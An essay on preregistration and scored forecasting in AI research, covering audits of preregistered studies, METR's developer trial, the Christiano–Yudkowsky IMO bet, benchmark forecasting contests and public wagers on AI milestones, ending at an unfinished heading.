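From 2015, the journal *Psychological Science* gave a badge to articles with a preregistered study. Authors earned it by declaring that a permanent plan existed, and nobody reviewed the plan. Claesen and colleagues found 38 such plans but had to exclude 11, because seven lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis and it was unclear which document was the final plan for the other four.

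Of the 27 studies that could be checked, two followed the plan and one had changes that were all disclosed. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Some departures were harmless, and a good researcher may have to change a plan that proves unworkable. One team reported that it had tested 81 children instead of 80 because it recruited one by mistake. Readers could see that this change was trivial only because the team reported it.

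The problem extends beyond psychology's early adopters to sports science. *The Uptake of Preregistration* covers 134 preregistered articles in that field that stated a hypothesis. The original registration contained no hypothesis for 80 of them and a different hypothesis for another 13. Readers who saw "preregistered" in those 93 articles would have wrongly assumed that the stated hypothesis had been registered in advance.

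### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

AI developers have occasionally recorded what they expected from a model before it was ready. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before the model's training had finished. The team measured how often smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing, solved the problems. It then fitted a power law, in which the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a fixed power of the computing used in training, and extended the curve to GPT-4.

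OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group that OpenAI chose to plot and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a gamble by its odds or its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

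This was an impressive forecast, and OpenAI reported the miss. It falls short as a preregistration because the public saw the predictions and the results at the same time. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI about when it made the predictions and whether it made others that failed.

### METR's developer trial

In 2025 METR collected forecasts of how much AI tools would speed up programmers, then ran a randomized trial to measure the effect. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about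 2% to 39% longer.

Without the forecasts, many people would probably have said that they had suspected this result all along. The developers also misjudged their own experience, still believing after the trial that AI had made them about 20% faster. The forecasts were single numbers without probabilities, so nobody can calculate in bits how surprising the result was, but all three groups got the direction of the effect wrong.

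METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but announced in February 2026 that it was changing the design because the results had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The raw estimates now pointed to a speedup of about 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger.

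That revision was fair. A trial that loses the tasks where AI helps most will underestimate how much AI helps, and METR published the unsatisfactory estimates along with its reasons for distrusting them. The 19% slowdown was measured in sixteen people using early 2025 tools, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about AI in 2026.

### An audit that lists its own deviations

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) asked how far the models in academic papers lag behind the best ones available. They deposited a plan on the Open Science Framework, searched 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. They measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

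That number depends heavily on a rule in the plan. Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, and for those the pair assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The plan prevented the pair from choosing the assumption to suit the result, but the assumption could still be wrong.

Gringras and Salahshoor devote a section to the ways they departed from their plan:

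- They had meant to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers and switched to a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much per token.
- Where the two human coders disagreed, an AI model settled the matter under the direction of one of them. The plan had promised an independent third reviewer.
- The coders' agreement on which model a paper mainly tested was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A score below 0.80 should have halted the work, but their original check had given 0.90 and they missed the stop.
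- They left out several analyses that they had registered.

They also reported that the data did not support their prediction that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the frontier.

This is far more than most of the psychologists in Claesen's sample disclosed, and it lets readers estimate how much the deviations affected the results. For example, the audit concludes that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. One coder's labels alone would have given 50.2% and the other's 58.6%, so the unplanned AI referee did not create the finding. But readers have to ask the authors for the log of the referee's decisions and the register of smaller deviations. Gringras and Salahshoor describe the plan as a commitment they made before looking at the data, but they document only that its time stamp precedes the posting of their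 preprint, which could also be true of a plan written after some of the results were in.

### Should AI researchers preregister more?

In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue that AI research should adopt preregistration. The number of papers published each year in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, and policymakers have no easy way to tell which findings would hold up. When they wrote the paper, AI research venues did not require preregistration, though NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had hosted small preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021.

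AI evaluations leave at least as much room for selecting results as heart trials do. A team can try dozens of prompts, settings and harnesses and report the combination that makes a model look strong or weak. A preregistered plan would fix these choices in advance and put them on record. Papers often omit such details now. Of the papers Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 18% gave the date of the evaluation, and of those on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether it was on.

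Much AI research is exploratory and has no hypothesis to register. This is the usual objection to preregistration, and it is a good reason not to make it compulsory for everything. But it doesn't excuse researchers who present a pattern they found by exploring as if they had set out to test for it. They can avoid this by labeling the exploratory parts of a paper, which preregistration already allows.

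A more serious objection is that preregistration makes projects longer and more stressful. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge evidence of this, although the researchers who reported it still recommended preregistration. In AI, a delay can make a study obsolete. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026, and a registered report would add a round of review before the work could start. An ordinary preregistration is quicker, and researchers can use it to specify a rule for choosing the model, such as the top public model on a given index on the day of the test. But evidence from psychology suggests that ordinary preregistration is also weaker than a registered report.

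The speed of AI experiments also makes preregistration harder to verify than it usually is in medicine. A heart trial takes years, so a plan dated before the first patient enrolled almost certainly came before the results. But someone can test a language model in an afternoon, look at the scores and register a matching prediction that evening. A time stamp is convincing only if the results could not yet have existed, for instance because the developer had not released the model or because a third party was withholding the test questions.

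Researchers can reduce the work of preregistration by using a plan more than once. Gringras and Salahshoor intend to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028 with the same protocol. By then the plan will have been public for about two years, so it will be clear that they wrote it before seeing the new data.

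## Dated forecasts and how they measure surprise

The forecasts in METR's trial did not include probabilities. When a forecaster gives a probability as well as a date, anyone can work out afterwards how surprising the result was.

### Scoring a probability

Surprisal is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero when p is 100%, grows by one bit each time p halves, and is infinite when p is 0%.

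In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for checking weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability for "yes" and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Both scores reward honesty. Suppose someone believes an event has a 16% chance but says 8% to look skeptical. By their own beliefs, their expected surprisal is 0.16 × 3.64 + 0.84 × 0.12, or about 0.68 bits, compared with 0.63 if they had said 16%. Their expected Brier score also gets worse, rising from 0.134 to 0.141.

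The Brier score and surprisal differ most on events that forecasters thought nearly impossible. If such an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their surprisals are 6.6 and 10.0 bits. Surprisal is therefore better at exposing false certainty, but it also penalizes someone more heavily for one terrible forecast among a hundred good ones.

### A one-bit disagreement about the math olympiad

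The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and graders award up to seven points for each proof. About 8% of contestants win gold.

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. They staked credibility on the outcome instead of money.

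| | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal if an AI wins gold | 3.64 bits | 2.64 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Surprisal if no AI wins gold | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Brier score if an AI wins gold | 0.846 | 0.706 | 0.141 |
| Brier score if no AI wins gold | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

Yudkowsky stood to gain almost eight times as much from a gold as Christiano did from four years without one. This is fair because both men expected four years without a gold. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano asked him to name a higher number beforehand if he wanted more credit for a gold, so that he would also lose more if it didn't come. Christiano then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

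Yudkowsky's recorded forecast gave the gold a 16% chance, so his surprisal was 2.64 bits, which is substantial. People who remember that he won may misremember him as having predicted the gold. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a trader found the same question priced at 58% soon after it opened and bet it down to 40%. Someone who agreed with the lower price would have been less surprised, with a surprisal of 1.3 bits.

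One bit corresponds to a factor of two, so a reader who trusted the two men equally, and judged them only on this question, should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after an AI won gold. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor. Christiano included these ratios in his post, but a commenter objected that the factor of two was far too large and suggested something like 1.05. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the ratios to a footnote. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the IMO for a few hours at most, so the result mainly tested that brief thinking and was weak evidence about their broader views of AI.

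### Writing down the update in advance

Unlike Caplan and Barnett, Christiano also said how the result of the contest might change his other forecasts. He wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) These changes imply that a gold is a little over twice as likely if those things are coming as it is if they are not.

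If no AI had won gold in those four years, he should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7% and his 30% to about 28.3%, because a possible rise after a gold has to be balanced by a fall without one. He didn't state these figures, but they follow from the numbers he gave.

Christiano didn't think an IMO gold would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields that attract a lot of investment, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. He also had no trend in IMO results to extrapolate, so a gold couldn't show that extrapolating trends is a bad method. But he said it would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general, which made it harder for him to explain away a gold later as something nobody could have seen coming.

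He gave only a 4% chance to a second event, that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, because his real intuition was about hard problems rather than medals. An AI could win gold by solving four or five of the easier problems, especially if they happened to suit a computer, and he thought this kind of luck was fairly likely over four attempts. For the same reason, he put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20% and said that neither result would change his views.

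To prevent arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), in which case it would be problem 3. Commenters pointed out flaws in this rule, since some problems that defeat nearly every student have mechanical solutions. One of them, a former IMO silver medalist who had helped run a similar contest, thought 8% and 4% were much too close together. He noted that on the 2015 problems, a specialized program might score 35 of 42 points and still be nowhere near able to solve the final problem, which was in combinatorics.

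### Silver, gold and a perfect score

In July 2024, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Because of what Christiano had written, neither he nor Yudkowsky could claim this as a win.

AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule problem 3 was the hardest, and AlphaProof failed it. Without the exception that he had written two years earlier, Christiano and his critics would have had a lot to argue about. (They could still have argued about time, since AlphaProof took up to several days.)

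In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that a large language model had solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI statement that the result surprised even many of the company's researchers.

Both models failed problem 6. It was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so this time problem 6 counted as the hardest under the rule. Christiano had also said that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less.

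Even with written terms, Christiano noted on the market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that people were confused about whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of the year. Yudkowsky had at one point used the looser, end-of-year wording. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. By then, one reader of the original post admitted losing track of what the two men had disagreed about.

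A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote, reported perfect scores of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 666 human contestants matched them. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had a limited time to send their answers to the IMO organizers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, said four other models also scored 42 when he gave them the questions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents graded those four, so their scores are weaker evidence.

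A perfect score includes solving the hardest problem, whichever rule is used to pick that problem. The event that Christiano gave a 4% chance of happening by 2025 therefore happened in 2026. He was still correct that it was unlikely by 2025, and its absence by then amounted to only 0.06 bits of surprise under his forecast.

### How much did the 2025 gold show?

Shortly before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote down what he thought various results would mean in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). He called medals "a fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do. If the year's problems happened to suit machines, an AI could win gold without any new ability. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but expected it to win mostly by working through long case-by-case arguments, and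 said he might learn nothing from such a win. He thought a gold or silver from a language model would show that such models were improving at proofs, but would have limited relevance beyond that. He most wanted to see creative problem-solving.

In August he published his verdict in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for the most brutal. The models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 and failed the one rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the contest could show only that AI's ability lay between "medium" and "brutal".

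Burnham argued that people already knew this much. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, solved the hardest of the five when testers let it make many attempts and pick its best. Burnham also read the new proofs and found that most of them took the obvious route. On the easiest problem, the models used paragraphs of algebra to prove something a person can see in a picture.

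He did give the models credit for reliability. They had one submission per problem and wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap, although no program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language.

The July article is good evidence that Burnham wasn't shifting the goalposts when he played down the gold medal after an AI had won it. He had already said that a gold could be uninformative, explained why, and described the kind of contest in which that would happen. The silver medalist who commented on Christiano's post had made much the same point three years earlier. Burnham also relied on someone else's difficulty ratings.

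But one part of his earlier article is hard to reconcile with the later one. He had given a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. He had also said that solving either problem would be, at a minimum, "a leap forward in their proof-writing capabilities". The models solved problem 3, an outcome with a surprisal of 4.3 bits under his forecast. In August he called the progress incremental and didn't mention the 5%.

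His explanation is reasonable. He had used the problem's position in the contest as a stand-in for its difficulty, but problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, was only medium this time. He would have been right if he had written "a problem that Chen rates 35 or higher". The August article is a fair analysis of what the models could do, but he should have said in it that his forecast had missed before explaining why the miss mattered so little.

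Burnham and Christiano may disagree less than they seem to. In early 2022, a gold by 2025 would have been major evidence about the speed of AI progress. By July 2025, AlphaProof and Deep Think had already provided much of that evidence, and Burnham asked only what the contest added. The gold is far more surprising when compared with what people expected in 2022 than with what they expected the week before.

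### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

A single question is weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill, as Christiano acknowledged when he wished for a bigger portfolio of bets. Groups of forecasters have answered larger sets of questions.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems with short answers, and the second, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams in subjects from high school to professional level. The third tested whether a system can recognize what is happening in videos, and the fourth tested whether it can classify images altered to fool it.

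| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters overestimated progress only on the altered images, the one benchmark that tested robustness.

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Steinhardt thought the forecast of 52% for 2025 was surprisingly high, but Google's Minerva model almost reached it three years early. One of his students, Alexander Wei, had predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei later joined OpenAI and recalled his prediction when he announced the company's IMO gold.

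The prizes were only about $20 per person per question, so perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a prediction about 2026. Even for that date, four years later, they had put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four.

Forecasters did better the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' predictions for June 2023, including Steinhardt's own, which he had published in July 2022 as full probability distributions. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result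 again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned the previous summer that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because someone could probably reach 74.2% just by combining two existing methods.

After the first year, Steinhardt assumed that machine learning experts would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. After the second, he thought the experts had done better than the generalists. He pointed out that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while in the second year he had formal forecasts to compare. People probably think harder when they have to write down a number.

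The Metaculus crowd also overestimated progress. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the forecast displayed beside the 2023 result has a median of 76.3%, and the result fell just below the range that held the middle half of the forecast's probability. A few weeks after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. This score came too late and wouldn't have counted anyway, because the contest didn't allow calculators. If the rule had been looser and the deadline slightly later, the crowd's forecast would have been too low.

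By March 2025, the median forecast for the next open date was 97.2%. Four years earlier, Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 52% for 2025.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in particular fields and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent track records, who made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. They answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate technology and other subjects. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of these now have known answers.

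The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Their accuracy differed on AI. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3% to an AI winning IMO gold by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. The surprisal was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts, whose figure is close to Christiano's.

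The superforecasters did badly on MATH too. Steinhardt found that in the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that any system would score above 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, and another model passed 55% within a year. The experts did better in the first stage, but perhaps only because they had already heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a lot in the final stage, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again, which is a good example of people learning from a recorded miss.

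Some bad forecasts come from not knowing what AI can already do. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists estimated the risk that AI would help someone cause an epidemic. They also forecast when an AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then had virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3, which they tested in April 2025, already matched a top team.

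The respondents had also estimated how such a result would affect the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including the one in virology. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and governments required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Like Christiano's written updates, these conditional forecasts make it hard for the experts who gave them to say later that the virology test was never important. They could fairly say that a written test differs from laboratory work, but then they should also explain why they had expected the test to matter.

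The institute used this method again in August 2025, when it recruited 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results of a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters also had to say in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of the risk.

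### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the coming year. The 421 people who took part were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI helped compare the participants' median forecasts with the results.

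| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
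| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were too optimistic about coding, greatly overestimated public concern, and underestimated cybersecurity and computer use. Their largest miss in dollar terms was AI revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half even though they expected more from AI than almost anyone. The starting value was partly out of date because it used an August figure for OpenAI. The true total was about $6.4 billion, but tripling even that would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

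The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the low forecast for weapons fits the finding that biosecurity experts underestimated what models could do. Nobody could score a fourth forecast, on persuasion, because OpenAI had removed that category.

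Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% did, which is good. For revenue, only 58% did, so many forecasters were too confident.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than the other forecasters, but the gap was small enough to be chance. Someone can think that AI will excel on every benchmark and still take decades to replace workers, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't settle how soon human-level machines will arrive.

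The benchmarks also change. The maintainers of OSWorld altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period, so the starting score and the result don't measure quite the same thing. Costa found another weakness in such forecasts. In his record of AI progress, 52 of the 71 quantitative observations came from METR's time horizon. Forecasters who extend the same trend line may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right.

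### Excuses that are sometimes true

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that few of them simply admitted it when they were wrong, and he catalogued seven defenses they used. People who forecast AI use all seven of these defenses.

Some experts said that they had been **almost right**. Anyone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. In AI, someone who had forecast an IMO gold in 2024 could point to Google's score of 28, one point short of gold, although Google's systems had taken much longer than the rules allow. This defense is fair when an independent score shows how close the event came, but much weaker when the forecaster has to imagine how things might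 have gone.

Others said that only the timing was off. Someone who had predicted that an AI would solve the hardest IMO problem by 2025 could say this now, since two AIs did so in 2026. They would be right that being a year late is different from being wrong about whether machines can do it at all. But the date was part of the forecast, so they would still have lost to Christiano, who gave it a 4% chance of happening by 2025. They could have avoided the problem by giving a probability for each year. Without those probabilities, someone who predicts AGI for next year five years in a row can use the same defense each time.

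The Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress on MATH by more than bad timing can explain, as their forecasts for later years show. They predicted 21% for June 2023, and the result was 69.6%. Timing did hurt their 2022 forecast, which would have looked far better if Google had published Minerva a day later instead of on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline.

A forecaster can also argue that **the conditions for a fair test were missing**. The people who predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified may be justified in arguing this. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained their seven-point miss, because earlier estimates put the share of faulty problems at only 5 to 10%. OpenAI later found faulty tests in at least 16% of the problems, which could account for the miss. This isn't certain, though, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

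Experts also blamed **a shock from outside**, an event that their theory didn't cover. A forecaster who underestimated scores on MATH might say that nobody could have foreseen Minerva. That excuse is weaker than blaming a war that cut off the supply of chips, because scores rise mainly through new methods, and a forecast of the best score is partly a forecast of whether someone will invent one.

A related defense is that the subject is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast. If so, the forecaster should have given a wider range. People who say this after a miss should also give up credit for their earlier successes.

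**An unlikely event may also simply have happened.** Christiano could say this about the gold, because events with an 8% chance should occur about once in twelve or thirteen tries. It would take a longer record to refute him. If someone gives 8% to each of ten unrelated events and those forecasts are right, the chance that three or more of the events happen is about 4%.

Finally, some experts said they had made **the right mistake**. For example, someone who overestimated the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic could say that it is better to worry too much than too little. That may be true for government policy, but it is a poor reason to report a false probability. An official can decide that a 1.5% risk justifies expensive precautions without pretending that the risk is 15%.

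Tetlock accepted that any of these defenses might be true in a given case, but he was suspicious because experts used them unevenly. Experts said they had almost been right when their forecasts failed, but rarely said they had almost been wrong when their forecasts succeeded. A reader can apply the same check to anyone who explains away a failed AI forecast, by looking for a time when that person discounted a successful one for the same reason.

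Tetlock also asked some experts in advance how much they would change their minds if a rival's prediction came true. When it did, the losing experts generally changed their minds much less than they had said they would. Readers can check Christiano in the same way, since he wrote down both the 25% and the 40%.

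## Public wagers on AI milestones

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their credibility. When people bet money, anyone can calculate each side's minimum confidence from the odds.

### Working out confidence from the odds

Suppose someone risks R dollars to win W dollars and has a probability p of winning. Their average gain is pW − (1 − p)R, which is zero at the break-even probability, p = R/(R + W). Someone who bets to make money should accept only if they think their chance of winning is higher than that.

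In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be able to write top-quality mathematics papers on its own by 2030. Litt gave 3:1 odds, risking $750 to win $250, so his break-even probability was 75%. His expected gain would be $150 if he had a 90% chance of winning, and $10 if he had a 76% chance.

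Litt's odds imply that he gave AI at most a 25% chance, so he can't say later that he had thought it was a toss-up. An AI success would carry at least 2 bits of surprisal for him, compared with at least 1 bit for the loser of a bet at even odds. The odds give only a minimum, so the real figure may be much higher in either case.

Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so the bet could have been sensible even if he thought AI would probably fail. People don't always expect the outcome they bet on.

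The calculation also assumes that people bet to make money. One person who took a similar bet in 2022 wrote that the amount would hardly affect their life and that they were betting to show others they took their own beliefs seriously. Someone betting for that reason might accept odds that are slightly too low.

### David Levy and the chess computers

In 1968, the chess player David Levy beat John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, in a friendly game. McCarthy said a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that none would, according to the Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*. Other AI researchers later joined the bet, bringing the total to £1,250.

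The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that no program was good enough to be worth a formal match until 1977. In 1978 he played six games in Toronto against the strongest program of the day and won the match 4½ to 1½, and with it the bet. But the program won one game and failed to win another from a winning position. Levy wrote that he had been right in 1968, but that his opponent was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible". The result of the bet alone does not show that the program's strength surprised him.

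The Chess Programming Wiki records that Levy won a second bet, which ran for five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He also offered a prize to the first team whose program could beat him, and in 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought.

In 1973, Levy also wrote that he would still win his bet if it ran for another ten years, and he was right by about a year. He wrote that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov 24 years later. In 1996, after his own defeat, Levy said he would stake his life that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2. Levy won bets about his own games but was much worse at predicting how computers would do against other people.

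### An offer to people who expected AGI soon

In April 2022, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, claimed a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. Takers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3:1 odds in the pair's favor.

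Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against the pair's $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the later one. The pair therefore needed a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. When Barnett announced the bets, he wrote that he thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet but expected it to make money on average. With a 40% chance of winning, for example, the average gain would have been $300. A reader who knew only that he had bet against rapid progress might have wrongly concluded that he thought it unlikely.

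When the best MATH score jumped that summer, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chances of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These were the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate each bet now had an expected value of zero. He later reviewed the whole list and found fault with almost every item.

| Milestone | What Barnett thought later |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing already scores 25%, and scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
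| A training run using over 10³⁰ calculations or hardware time worth $1 billion | The existing trend would get there easily if it lasted another 3.5 years |
| Above 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Above 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the IMO | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard it is |
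| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | The pair were probably right about this one |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives |

The pair would lose if any two of the seven milestones were reached. If each had an independent 30% chance, the pair would lose 67% of the time. AI milestones are not independent, since a better model can reach several at once, but there were still many ways for the pair to lose.

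On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said he expected to lose because he now thought AGI was closer than he had before, and because he hadn't noticed that the pair would lose unless progress slowed a lot. The loss was therefore evidence about both AI progress and how carelessly he had picked the milestones.

Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. He doubted that AI had reached even the MMLU milestone, because GPT-4 averaged 86.4% but the bet required 80% on each of 57 subjects. But he thought that he could now win only on a technicality, and that this wouldn't be interesting. Besiroglu conceded in December, and both men paid. About three years after the offer, a commenter noted that AI had reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not those involving the dishwashing robot and the Tesla.

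### Papers good enough for the *Annals*

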